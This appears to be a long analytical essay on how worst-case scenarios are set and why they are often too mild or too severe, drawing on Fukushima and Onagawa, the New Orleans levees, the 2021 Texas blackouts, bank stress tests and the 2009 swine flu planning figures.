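The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer than Fukushima Daiichi to the epicentre of the 2011 earthquake and was hit by a wave of about the same height, but all three of its reactors shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had also started with a design tsunami of about 3 m, after interviewing local people in 1968. But its committee of civil engineers also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose height at the site nobody knew, and placed the plant at an elevation of 14.8 m.

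The estimate for Onagawa then rose even more than the one for Fukushima, to 9.1 m in 1987 and 13.6 m in 2002. Tohoku Electric never had to choose between accepting a new figure and rebuilding the plant, because it had originally built the plant high enough that each new estimate was still below the height of the site.

Onagawa's owner had a stronger reason to be cautious, because the plant is in a narrow inlet that amplifies tsunamis, on a coast with a history of enormous ones. Luck also helped. The earthquake lowered the ground by about 1 m, which left the site only about 0.8 m above the 13 m wave. Water still entered one reactor's basement through a seawater pipe and disabled two generators, but one of the five outside power lines had survived.

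At Tokai Daini, a plant about 100 km south of Fukushima, a small improvement, a new wall around the seawater pumps, made a large difference. Synolakis and Kânoğlu date the wall's completion to 9 March 2011, two days before the tsunami. The pumps stood in two pits, and workers had sealed the pipe openings in only one. Water entered the other and disabled the pump for one generator, but the remaining two generators kept running. The wave there was only 5.4 m high, so the plant faced a much less severe test than Fukushima did.

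### The flood at Blayais

French operators had a warning in December 1999, when a storm surge at high tide flooded part of the Blayais nuclear plant near Bordeaux. Two reactors lost some of their power supply, and the storm blocked road access. Investigators found that the dikes were too low and that rooms with emergency equipment were poorly protected.

In response, French regulators ordered all 19 nuclear stations in the country to reconsider every way they might flood, including combinations of extreme events. Some stations raised their dikes, and all had to make vulnerable rooms and foundations watertight. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the work took seven years and cost 110 million euros, or about 6 million per station.

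Japan belonged to the international agency that studied the Blayais flood, and Japanese experts knew about it, but they did not thoroughly re-examine flood protection at their own plants. The French improvements have not been tested by a flood like the one at Fukushima, so nobody knows how well they would perform. They show that regulators can reopen a design standard for a whole country at a modest price, though the French regulators did so only after a real flood.

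### The dispute over whether the accident was preventable

The Carnegie Endowment concludes that TEPCO and NISA could have prevented the accident by following international practice, as do Synolakis and Kânoğlu. Almost three years before the flood, TEPCO had calculations that came close to its actual height. Several of the remedies were ordinary engineering, such as moving generators and switchgear to higher ground or sealing the rooms they were in.

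TEPCO disagreed. Its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* called the 2008 calculations hypothetical and emphasised that the real earthquake fitted neither of the models the company had tried. The second point is true. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about 16 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.2, and the fault broke over a far larger area.

The courts have mostly sided with the company's executives and with the government.

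- In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay 13.32 trillion yen, or $97 billion, for failing to prepare for a tsunami, as Fortune (2022) reported. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order three years later, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025).
- Three former executives were also acquitted of criminal negligence, and The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs* reports that prosecutors lost the appeal.
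- In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not responsible either, which overturned three lower rulings, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, published by an anti-nuclear group.
- On 2 September 2026 a court in Osaka rejected another claim against the state because regulation could hardly have averted the accident. It ordered TEPCO to compensate some of the evacuees, Zhang Jing (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

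These rulings decide legal liability, a narrower question than whether better engineering would have worked. The High Court judge, Toshikazu Kino, thought TEPCO should have respected the official earthquake warning. But he found the warning too weak a basis for requiring urgent construction work, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and found that the tsunami was "not foreseeable".

The doubts about prevention are most convincing for a sea wall. The 2008 calculation predicted the highest water at the ends of the site and a height of only about 10 m in front of the reactors, so a wall designed to match it might have been too low in the middle. The wall might also not have been finished in time. Watertight rooms and higher switchgear would have depended less on predicting the exact height and direction of the wave.

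The National Research Council found it "puzzling" that TEPCO showed so little urgency, since the company had acted quickly on other new information about earthquakes and tsunamis. The Council thought that extra protection could have reduced the damage and given the operators more time, though it cautioned that the protection might still have failed in March 2011. TEPCO seems to have had enough evidence to stop relying on equipment that a 10 m wave would destroy, even though it could not have known that a 13 m wave was coming.

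### Why large revisions meet more resistance than small ones

TEPCO accepted the tsunami estimates of 5.7 m and 6.1 m and quickly acted on them. They came from the industry's agreed method, and the company could deal with them by raising some pumps. It responded to the estimates above 8 m by requesting research. Those estimates came from disputed assumptions, and protecting the plant against them might have required a new harbour wall.

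It is hard to tell how much the cost influenced the company's scientific judgement. But cost can distort a standard even if everyone is honest. If a small correction needs little evidence and a large, expensive one needs near-certainty, the people who set the standard will make the small corrections and reject the large ones, so the largest errors will last longest.

Each delay also looks safe. If a tsunami comes about once in 1,000 years, the risk of one striking during a three-year study is only 0.3%. An organisation that keeps commissioning studies for 40 years runs a risk of about 4%, although it may never have made a decision that looked reckless.

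The IAEA recommends taking temporary measures as soon as a new estimate exceeds the old one, while scientists continue to check the new figure. Operators can seal a door or move a spare generator without agreeing on the height of the largest possible wave. Japan now requires existing plants to meet new standards.

A regulator that wants to revise a standard still needs trustworthy data from the operator. Chubu Electric, another Japanese power company, began work on an 18 m sea wall at its Hamaoka plant within weeks of the Fukushima accident. In September 2026 its president said he and the chairperson would resign over manipulated earthquake safety data for two reactors, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026).

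### Levees in New Orleans

A project can take so long to build that its standard is out of date before the work is finished. The US Congress authorised a new system of levees and floodwalls for New Orleans in 1965, after Hurricane Betsy flooded the city. The Army Corps of Engineers expected to finish it in 13 years, but when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005, completion was not expected until 2015.

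The Corps designed the system for a "standard project hurricane", which the US Weather Bureau had defined in 1959 using storms from 1900 to 1956. This was the most severe hurricane considered reasonably characteristic of the region, and the definition excluded extremely rare combinations of conditions. The British definition of a reasonable worst-case scenario has a similar exclusion.

The standard storm had a central pressure of about 935 millibars, and a lower pressure generally means a stronger hurricane. In 1969, four years after Congress approved the project, Hurricane Camille hit the neighbouring Mississippi coast with a pressure of roughly 900 millibars. Government meteorologists revised the standard storm in 1979, but the Corps did not redesign the system to match. Katrina had a pressure of 920 millibars when it reached Louisiana.

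The official investigation, by the Interagency Performance Evaluation Task Force (IPET), found that parts of the system were also lower than their designers had intended. Engineers had confused two reference levels for the height of the sea, which left some canal floodwalls 1 to 2 feet too low. Elsewhere the land had sunk, lowering some structures by more than 2 feet.

IPET counted 50 major breaches. In 46 of them, water flowed over the top and eroded the structure. The other four were foundation failures that happened before the water reached the design level, so designing for a stronger storm would not have prevented them. About two-thirds of the floodwater came through breaches, so if the levees had survived overtopping, the city would still have flooded, but with far less water.

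The Corps then spent about $14 billion on a stronger system, designed for a 100-year storm. The new levees are sinking as the sea rises. In 2019 the Corps warned that they could fall below the 100-year standard as early as 2023 unless it raised them.

### The Texas grid in February 2021

Planners can update a worst case regularly and still prepare only for the last disaster. Before each winter, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, checked whether it would have enough power in an extreme case. For the winter of 2020–21, it based extreme demand on the weather of February 2011, when a cold spell caused blackouts.

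| | ERCOT's extreme case | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | About 67,200 megawatts | About 76,800 megawatts, if there had been no power cuts |
| Generating capacity lost | About 14,000 megawatts | About 34,000 megawatts on average for two days |

The two figures for lost capacity are not fully comparable, because ERCOT's figure covers only gas, coal and similar plants, and its scenarios treated low wind separately, but the gap is still very large. ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts, more than 4.5 million people lost power, and over 200 died.

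*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central United States* (2021), a joint report by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, attributed 44% of the failures at generating units to freezing and 31% to fuel problems, mostly with natural gas. The cold was another common cause, raising demand for heating while it froze power plants and gas wells. Some of the power cuts then shut down gas facilities, which left power stations with even less fuel.

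The grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles a second, stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many more generators would have disconnected automatically to prevent damage, and the whole grid could have collapsed.

In the February 2021 cold wave, 81% of the generating-unit failures caused by freezing happened at temperatures above the limit the unit was supposed to withstand, so better weather forecasts would not have been enough. After the blackouts of 2011, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation had recommended protecting plants against the cold, but Texas left most of this to the owners.

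Winter protection is now compulsory for power plants. The national standard defines extreme cold for each plant as a temperature so low that only 0.2% of winter hours since 2000 have been colder, an average of about four hours per winter. Owners must recalculate it periodically, so it can change with new evidence. But starting in 2000 leaves out the severe cold of December 1989, which also caused blackouts in Texas.

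### Dams and the largest possible rainfall

Some standards are meant never to be exceeded. American engineers design the spillways of the most dangerous dams for floods caused by "probable maximum precipitation", traditionally defined as the greatest rainfall physically possible at a place over a given period. If more water arrives than the spillway can carry, it may flow over the dam, and an earth dam can then wash away.

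Engineers estimate this maximum from the largest storms on record. They move each storm to the places where it could plausibly have happened and increase its rainfall to allow for the wettest air observed there. Suppose a storm dropped 20 inches of rain from air that held 2 inches of water in total, and the wettest air on record for that place and season held 2.6 inches. The engineers would multiply the rainfall by 2.6/2 to get 26 inches.

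The estimate depends on historical records of storms and moisture. Warming makes both records less reliable as limits, because air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius it warms. If the maximum moisture rises at that rate, 2°C of warming increases the estimate in this example from 26 inches to nearly 30. Changes in the winds and structure of storms could make the true increase larger or smaller.

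Engineers use estimates of probable maximum precipitation for about 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people, and for about 50 nuclear plants. The US National Academies reviewed the estimation method in *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024). By then, the federal government had not published a new regional estimate since 1999, and some estimates in use were decades older, although several states had commissioned their own.

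The National Academies recommended abandoning the idea of an absolute maximum. They redefined probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with an extremely low chance of being exceeded in any year during a given climate period. Engineers would have to specify both the chance and the period. In the long run, the National Academies want engineers to use detailed climate models that can simulate extreme storms nobody has yet observed.

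The new method will take years to develop, and existing dams will keep their present spillways in the meantime. If the rainfall estimate for a dam rises from 26 to 30 inches, its owner may have to widen the spillway, raise the dam, or keep the reservoir lower.

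## Why organisations choose mild scenarios

In most organisations, as for the owner of a dam, a severe scenario means extra cost, work or embarrassment for the people who choose it or for their managers. People can also choose a mild scenario without trying to avoid these problems, because they have stopped believing that a disaster could happen.

### Pay and the expectation of rescue

A few years before the banking crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority began holding seminars with banks about stress testing. In his 2009 speech, Haldane described the first seminar. Officials asked which shocks the banks routinely used in their tests. The shocks were very modest, so the officials asked why.

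One banker replied that staff had "absolutely no incentive" to run severe tests and show them to management. He said that in such a shock they would very likely lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to step in to save the bank and others like it. The other bankers stared at their shoes and the officials were aghast, but Haldane later concluded that the banker had been right on both counts.

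Suppose a team at a bank makes loans that earn £10 million in a normal year but lose £400 million in a crisis, which has a 4% chance of happening each year. The bank has £100 million of capital behind the loans, and the state covers any further loss. The team receives a tenth of the profits and pays for none of the losses.

| Who gains or loses | Average result per year |
|---|---|
| Everyone together, including the state | Loss of £6.4 million |
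| Shareholders, before paying the team | Gain of £5.6 million |
| The team | Gain of £0.96 million |

The loans are a bad idea overall, but the team and the shareholders both do better if nobody looks closely at the crisis. A team leader who stays for five years also has an 82% chance of leaving before a crisis happens.

The American economists Guttentag and Herring had described this problem more than 20 years earlier, in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (1986). They pointed out that banks paid loan officers according to current revenue, and that the officers had often moved to another job by the time a loan went bad. During a boom these officers gained influence over policy, while the staff responsible for limiting risk lost it. Haldane saw the same shift of power before 2007.

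Haldane also drew on a later exercise in which officials asked banks to run a recession scenario through their models. Some replied that they did this only once a year for the regulator and that a new test would take months. He concluded that the banks were using stress tests to manage regulation instead of risk. According to the Risk.net article *BoE stability chief calls for stress war games*, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, also found that banks had used unrealistically mild scenarios and often ignored the results.

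The account of the seminar is still only an anecdote about one unnamed banker, told by an official whose own institution had failed to foresee the crisis. The others' silence suggests they agreed, but it doesn't show how many banks had chosen mild tests for this reason. The expectation of rescue is also a weaker motive for managers than for lenders. When the American bank Continental Illinois collapsed in 1984, the authorities guaranteed its depositors and other creditors, but its shareholders and managers lost heavily. Even if staff had no reason to offer severe tests, senior managers who understood this had a good reason to ask for them.

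### The cost of admitting a risk

TEPCO published its own account of the Fukushima accident in June 2012, and critics called it self-justification. The company then set up a reform task force under a committee that included outside experts. In October the task force produced a much franker document. AFP's *Japan's TEPCO admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012) reports that the company admitted playing down the tsunami risk "for fear of the financial and regulatory costs".

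The document is less clear-cut than the news agency's summary. TEPCO (2012) named five underlying causes of its failure to deal with the tsunami risk. Only one was the fear that disclosing its tsunami studies would lead to an immediate shutdown of the plant. The other four were organisational weaknesses, such as slow management decisions and poor information sharing between departments.

TEPCO gave fear a larger role in explaining why it had stopped adding protection against severe accidents of any kind after 2002. Three of the six causes it listed were fears: that new measures would help people suing the company, that they would alarm local residents and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement, and that the plant would have to close until the work was finished. Both passages that AFP quoted come from this part of the document.

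TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) gave a fuller analysis. The Japanese power companies' federation, to which TEPCO belonged, had strongly opposed making severe-accident measures compulsory. It worried about the cost and about a lawsuit seeking to cancel another nuclear plant's permit. In 2008 TEPCO estimated that a barrier against the highest calculated tsunami would cost tens of billions of yen.

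Fear of admitting a risk also kept TEPCO from taking cheaper measures. Its staff assumed that local communities and regulators would accept only perfect protection, and that acknowledging any need for tsunami measures would mean the existing plant was unsafe. In 2006 a trainee at headquarters worked out what would happen to one reactor at various flood heights and what could be done about it. Nobody seriously considered these ideas at the time, though TEPCO later judged some of them useful.

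There are reasons both to trust and to doubt these admissions. TEPCO faced massive financial claims, as DW reported, so it had little to gain in court by confessing to a motive. But it also needed to regain public trust to run its other nuclear plants, and showing remorse could help. The task force was also describing the motives of the "former nuclear power management", whose members may have remembered them differently.

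### Supervisors who test their own work

A bank supervisor has a different reason to prefer good news. If its stress test finds that banks are weak, people will ask why it let them become weak. In his essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Aikman argues that this conflict of interest biases official tests towards reassuring results. Officials also build their careers in a small circle of central banks, international institutions and regulated firms, where they gain little from a test that upsets the markets. AI developers face a similar conflict when they assess the risks of their own models.

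Aikman points to the language of the Bank of England's reports. In 2016 the Bank said its test had revealed some inadequacies at three banks. By 2021 it was describing the test as a "cross-check" on its existing judgement that the system was resilient. The six largest lenders all passed again in 2025, according to Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025). Aikman thinks officials put too little effort into asking whether the results are plausible, though he does not accuse anyone of rigging the tests.

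He contrasts the Bank's 2021 test with the IMF's October 2020 test, whose results were much less reassuring. This fits his argument, but the two tests differed in much more than who ran them.

| | Bank of England, 2021 | IMF, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | Major British banks | About 350 banks in 29 countries and territories |
| Main source of loss estimates | Largely the banks' own models | Simpler models based on published accounts |
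| Average capital ratio at the start | 16.0% | 13.2% |
| Average capital ratio at its lowest | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| Average fall | 5.5 percentage points | 3.9 percentage points |

The British figures are from the Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2021). The IMF figures are from *Will Banks Remain Adequately Capitalized?* by Caparusso, Raddatz and colleagues. They are for the harsher scenario simulated in that paper and exclude the effects of loan guarantees and other support for banks.

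On average, the supervisor's test was harder on its banks than the outsider's was. The British banks did better partly because they started with more capital. In the test by Caparusso and colleagues, starting capital was also the main difference between the banks that failed to meet minimum requirements and the rest. The failing banks held 14% of the assets in the sample, or 8.3% after the support measures.

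The IMF's test also left out bank runs and the spread of losses between banks, which are among the gaps Aikman criticises in official tests. An IMF annex (2020) describes the methods as simpler than those its staff usually use to assess a single country. A fair test of Aikman's argument would compare results from a supervisor and a body that does not supervise the banks, with both examining the same banks using the same data and scenario.

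Outside assessors can also reach reassuring conclusions. The IMF's *United Kingdom* (2022), a full assessment of the country's financial sector, found that the sector had weathered the pandemic well, and credited reforms since the 2008 crisis and an effective official response. Before 2007, IMF assessments had also found most banking systems robust. The IMF has no supervisory record to protect, so that conflict of interest cannot explain these findings.

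The supervisor's decision about what to publish is a related problem. Aikman cites a 2024 paper by Parlasca, *Stress Tests by an Informed Regulator*, which models regulators' incentives when they disclose results. To see why those incentives matter to depositors, suppose 80 of 100 banks are strong, but depositors cannot tell which.

- If every weak bank fails the test, depositors know that a bank that passed is strong.
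- If half the weak banks pass, 80 of the 90 that passed are strong, or 89%.
- If all 100 banks pass, the chance that any one of them is strong is still 80%, so depositors have learned nothing.

A regulator who makes a stress test milder so that fewer banks fail it also makes a pass less informative. But a regulator can have good reasons for holding back details. Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests* describes a model in which solvent banks depend on short-term loans that nervous lenders may refuse to renew. In good times lenders assume that banks are healthy on average, and the regulator does best by withholding information about particular banks. A well-meaning regulator and a self-protective one might therefore publish the same reassuring summary.

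### Disaster myopia

Haldane took the term disaster myopia from Guttentag and Herring, who defined it as a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of rare shocks. They attributed it to two mental shortcuts. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so a disaster seems less likely as memories of it fade. Managers also have limited attention, so they treat a risk's probability as zero once it seems unlikely enough.

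Forgetting and rational learning can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a banker initially puts the chance of a debt crisis at 1 in 25 each year, with as much confidence as 25 years of data would justify. After *n* years without a crisis, the standard rule for updating such an estimate gives

1 / (25 + *n*)

After 25 quiet years the estimate is 1 in 50, and after 75 it is 1 in 100. If the bank ignores anything with less than a 2% chance, it will stop planning for the crisis in the 26th year. Yet if the true chance has always been 4% a year, 25 quiet years in a row would happen more than a third of the time. Lowering the estimate is reasonable, but treating a small probability as zero is not, because the loss could destroy the bank.

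Guttentag and Herring illustrated the pattern with loans to foreign governments and companies. Only two of about 800 foreign bonds sold in the United States in the 1920s missed any payments during that decade. By 1937, 84% of the bonds were at least partly in default. Four decades later, few bankers who remembered this were still working, and American banks again lent heavily abroad. In December 1982, four months after a debt crisis began, the nine largest international banks in the US had claims on Mexico equal to 45% of their capital and claims on Brazil equal to 49%.

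A written rule may not prevent forgetting either. In the 14th century, three large Florentine banks collapsed after Edward III of England defaulted. The Medici bank later prohibited its branches from lending to rulers, but it made exceptions and eventually lent heavily to Edward IV. Defaults by rulers contributed to the bank's decline.

Competition leads even banks that remember past crises to neglect the risk of another. A bank that charges borrowers extra to cover a rare crisis will lose customers to one that ignores the danger, and may wait decades to be proved right. Guttentag and Herring also thought that supervisors were likely to share the bankers' optimism in good times. American supervisors began pressing banks about their foreign loans only after the loans had become very large. Haldane suggested that the authorities should design the scenarios because they ought to be less prone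 to disaster myopia than banks. But in the same speech he said officials were "just as likely" to succumb to biases after a long period of stability.

Guttentag and Herring acknowledged a serious weakness in the theory. Nobody knows the true probability of a rare economic shock, so nobody can prove that a bank underestimated it, even after the shock has happened. They compared themselves to doctors who recognise a disease by its symptoms before anyone has found the cause. One symptom is that a bank has not even collected figures on how much it would lose in such a shock.

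### Plans written to reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke went further and argued that some plans, which he called "fantasy documents", are never likely to work and mainly serve to reassure. His examples include plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power station and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. The planners had little or no experience of such events, so they treated them as larger versions of familiar ones, such as small spills or ordinary evacuations. In Clarke's view, the plans helped persuade regulators and the public that the organisation was in control. The planners were not necessarily lying, since they could believe in the plans themselves.

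Some of the evidence on Fukushima fits this description. TEPCO admitted that it had conducted emergency training "just as a formality" and had not turned criticism of its exercises into improvements. Its emergency organisation was not designed for accidents at several reactors at once. The British health department's contingency plan for SARS is an even clearer case. The plan was missing, yet for years it reassured readers of the national risk assessment.

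But a plan can reassure people and still be useful. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published stress tests of the 19 largest American banks. Observers doubted the tests were strict enough, and the stress scenario soon became the central economic forecast, according to Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*. Even so, the tests measured how much capital each bank might need and convinced investors that most were solvent. Market conditions quickly improved. The Bank of England's 2016 test led the three banks with inadequacies to draw up plans to strengthen themselves.

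Plans for unfamiliar events can be practical too. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the US nuclear regulator ordered plants to prepare for the loss of large areas to fire or explosion. During the Fukushima emergency, staff pumped in water from fire engines and connected temporary batteries to the instruments, work very similar to what that order required. TEPCO concluded that having the American measures in place might have slowed the accident.

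Clarke's idea is therefore most useful for judging a particular plan. A plan is more than reassurance if the organisation has bought equipment, trained people or raised capital because of it, and revises it when an exercise goes badly. A plan can be wrong about the size of the event without being a fantasy, as the 2009 stress tests show.

### Telling motive from honest error

TEPCO's reaction to the 1999 flood at the French nuclear plant Blayais shows how hard it is to separate honest error from self-interest. Its staff studied why the French flood wall had failed and concluded that Japanese plants already allowed for the worst conceivable tsunami. They overlooked the more important lesson, that a flood could easily cut off all power. This looks like an honest mistake, but TEPCO also reported that its staff had been reluctant to investigate because new measures would cost money and create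 extra work, and might endanger its own plant's permit. Even the company's own investigators could not tell how much each of these mattered.

Mild scenarios are also common among people with no obvious motive for choosing them. Guttentag and Herring cite a survey of 3,000 American homeowners in areas prone to floods or earthquakes. The homeowners' insurance decisions showed the same tendency to neglect rare disasters, though some may have counted on government aid. Before 2007 most independent experts also failed to foresee the fall in American house prices.

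The seminar and TEPCO's admissions are good evidence that incentives made scenarios milder in at least some organisations, but they do not show by how much. An overly mild scenario is weak evidence of a motive, since short records and faulty models also produce mild scenarios. It would be stronger evidence if the same people chose milder scenarios when they had more to lose from a severe one. TEPCO did act faster on small tsunami revisions than on large ones, but scientists also disputed the large ones more.

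Incentives can also cause honest errors. Guttentag and Herring argued that bankers who expect a rescue, or whose pay depends on this year's profits, have little reason to gather information about rare shocks. They may sincerely believe that a mild scenario is severe enough because they never did the research that could have changed their minds. It is therefore more useful to ask what they did to find out, and who would have lost money or status if they had found something worse, than to ask whether they were sincere.

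## Worst cases that proved too severe, and how to judge one fairly

Investigators examined most of the worst cases described so far because something had gone wrong. Governments hold inquiries into disasters, but hardly anyone studies a sea wall that kept the water out. Alfaro and Drehmann's sample contained only banking crises, and few people outside Japan would know of the Onagawa plant if the same tsunami had not wrecked Fukushima Daiichi. These examples show how worst cases go wrong but not how often they are too mild, because nobody has counted the ones that were severe enough.

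### How many failures to expect

Suppose a country has 400 sites, far enough apart for their floods to be independent, and engineers have correctly built each one for the 1,000-year event. Over ten years the chance that no site meets a larger event is

0.999^4,000 ≈ 0.018

so there is a 98% chance of at least one exceedance, even though every standard is right. On average there will be four.

Counting all the exceedances is more informative, and it can reveal errors in both directions.

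| Exceedances at the 400 sites in ten years | Chance if every standard is right |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| 1 to 9 | 97.4% |
| 10 or more | 0.8% |

A count of ten or more would suggest that the standards are too mild, and a count of zero would suggest that they are stricter than stated. Smaller errors are hard to detect. For example, if the sites could really withstand only the 500-year event, the count would reach ten only about 28% of the time.

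The calculation also depends on the sites being independent. If they lie in groups of 20 along 20 coasts, and each storm hits a whole group equally, the average is still four exceedances in ten years, but the chance of at least one falls from 98% to 18%. A country like this could go decades without a failure, then have 20 sites fail together and seem to have built everything badly.

Overestimates are even harder to find than underestimates. A wall built for the 1,000-year flood has a 95% chance of standing for 50 years without such a flood, so an unused margin doesn't show that the wall was built too high. The clearest examples are worst cases for a particular event, which people could later compare with what happened.

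### The swine flu figures of 2009

In April 2009 a new influenza virus, H1N1, appeared in Mexico and the United States. The British government already had a pandemic plan, and it published new planning figures three times as the virus spread. *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the response, records the figures and the deaths.

| Date | Worst case for British deaths | Deaths recorded around that time |
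|---|---|---|
| November 2007 (the existing plan) | 750,000 | |
| July 2009 | 65,000 | 10 |
| September 2009 | 19,000 | 60 |
| October 2009 | 1,000 more | 137 |
| March 2010 | | 457 |

The July figure was about 140 times the final toll. The October figure was about three times the roughly 320 deaths that followed, which is a reasonable margin for a worst case.

The early figures were high partly because nobody knew how many people had caught the virus. Suppose doctors know of 2,000 cases and 20 of those patients have died. The fatality rate among known cases is 1%, but if another 18,000 people had such mild symptoms that they never saw a doctor, the true rate is 0.1%. In late April, Mexico had reported 149 deaths among 878 cases, though laboratories had confirmed only 18 of the deaths as H1N1. Many British infections turned out to be mild or symptomless, and many older people had some immunity.

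Officials also combined pessimistic assumptions. The July figure assumed that 30% of the population would fall ill and that 0.35% of those who did would die. If each rate had a 1-in-20 chance of being that high, and the two were unrelated, the chance of both being that high would be 1 in 400. Some people told Hine that setting every assumption at its most pessimistic value made the scenario extremely unlikely. She recommended reconsidering the term "reasonable worst case", which the government still uses.

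A worst case should usually be worse than the actual outcome, so the gap between them does not by itself prove an error. Treatment and vaccination may also have prevented some deaths, and Hine thought it impossible to know how many.

### What an overestimate costs

Hine put the cost of preparing for a pandemic at £655 million and the cost of the 2009 response at £587 million. The first sum included stocks of medicine and masks for later pandemics, so not all of the money was wasted. In June 2009 the government signed contracts for 132 million doses of vaccine, enough for two per person. One dose of the main vaccine later proved to be enough for most people, and most healthy adults proved not to need it at all. The government used a break clause in its contract with one supplier, Baxter Healthcare. The other, GlaxoSmithKline, had refused such a clause, and after negotiations the government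 took just under 35 million of the 90 million doses it had ordered from the company.

In its economic case, the government valued each life saved at £1.6 million. At that value, the response paid for itself if it prevented about 370 deaths, even without counting the illness it avoided. The preparations would have to prevent about 410 deaths on average to justify their cost. If there was a one-in-ten chance of needing them in a severe pandemic, they would have to prevent about 4,100 deaths in that pandemic, a small share of the deaths in the government's scenarios. Spending heavily could therefore be sensible even if most of the vaccine would probably go unused.

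The 2009 response also took skilled people's time. Health workers met flights from Mexico, tested suspected cases and traced contacts, and several contributors told Hine that these measures had gone on too long. They had found it difficult to switch from a plan for a worse pandemic to a more proportionate response.

The evidence on public trust is weaker. Journalists reported the figure of 65,000 deaths in somewhat alarmist headlines, while most people could see that the disease was mild. Hine thought this gap could have damaged the government's credibility, but she did not find that it had. There was almost no public dissent from doctors, politicians or commentators. Officials did not lower their long-term worst case after the false alarm, and still assumed 750,000 deaths from influenza in the 2014 risk assessment.

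Planners can also fail to act on a very high figure. When the Home Office checked local plans for handling the dead in May 2009, it found progress in planning for 55,000 deaths, gaps at 210,000 to 315,000, and larger gaps towards 750,000. Hine wrote that it would be unsatisfactory for the national plan to imply that services could cope with many thousands more deaths than they were equipped for. She asked ministers to decide how many deaths to plan for and then make sure the plans existed.

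### Treating a small chance as a certainty

Planners can also overreact to a worst case by ignoring how unlikely it is. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discusses an example in his 2008 review of the book *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books. In late 2001 Dick Cheney, the US vice president, learned that a Pakistani nuclear official had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

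Waldron applies this "One Per Cent Doctrine" to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Some American officials sincerely believed that Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction, and he suggests they might have put the chance at one in three or one in five. Iraq turned out to have none. Waldron writes that the war killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis. It also left the United States unable to use armed force against similar threats elsewhere, so acting on one worst case reduced its capacity to deal with others.

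Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people, and the action that prevents it kills 20,000. If the attack is certain, acting saves 80,000 lives. If the chance of an attack is 1%, acting prevents 1,000 deaths on average and causes 20,000. The deaths prevented equal the deaths caused when the chance is 20%. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the true figure is 1% or 33%, and Cheney's rule discouraged officials from finding out.

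Iraq is a less clear example of overestimation than swine flu, because Waldron believes some officials lied about the weapons and wanted the war for other reasons. If he is right, a severe scenario can serve the interests of the people who choose it, just as a mild one can.

### How severe a worst case should be

House prices fell further after 2006 than the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had assumed, but Frame and colleagues do not think that alone proves the test was flawed. Regulators could have chosen a scenario so extreme that the companies could never fail, but the cost might well have exceeded the benefits of financial stability.

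They do not calculate where the balance lies, but a simple example shows what it depends on. Suppose that each extra dollar of capital costs the economy 2 cents a year, for example through dearer mortgages. The company needs that dollar only in a crisis that uses up all the capital beneath it. If each dollar of uncovered loss does one dollar of harm, the extra capital is worth holding only if such crises come at least once in 50 years. If the company's failure spreads and each uncovered dollar does ten dollars of harm, it is worth preparing for a 500-year crisis. In general, the longest return period worth preparing for is

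harm done by each uncovered dollar of loss / yearly cost of each dollar of protection

The right severity therefore differs between institutions. A small lender that can fail without hurting anyone else needs a milder worst case than a company at the centre of the mortgage market. The harm has to include everyone's losses, though, because a calculation limited to the losses of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's shareholders would have justified much less capital.

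### Extra caution when harm is irreversible

This calculation assumes that planners choose once, with the information they have. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that they should be willing to pay more for protection when they expect to learn more later and a mistake cannot be undone. According to Publishers Weekly, his book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), which Waldron reviewed, tries to explain why people usually plan either "far too much" or "far too little".

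*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) draws on a 1974 argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who imagined a government deciding whether to let loggers clear a redwood forest. Suppose the timber is worth 100, and next year researchers will establish whether the standing forest is worth 20 or 160, with equal chances. The forest is worth 90 on average, so logging now gains 10 on average. A government that waits can log the forest if it proves to be worth 20, gaining 80, and keep it otherwise, for an average gain of 40. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth up to 30, which economists call its option value. Sunstein calls the extra amount worth paying to avoid an irreversible harm an "irreversibility premium".

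The premium is easy to misuse because, as Sunstein points out, every loss is irreversible in the sense that time cannot run backwards. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but hardly calls for a special principle. To justify the premium, an irreversible harm must also be large or destroy something that people do not regard as interchangeable with money, such as a species.

Precautions can be irreversible too. A company that installs equipment to cut its emissions cannot get all the money back if the danger proves small, and a country that replaces coal with nuclear power takes on other lasting risks. Sunstein therefore rejects a rule of always acting first. But he concludes that the irreversible damage from climate change justifies spending more to cut emissions.

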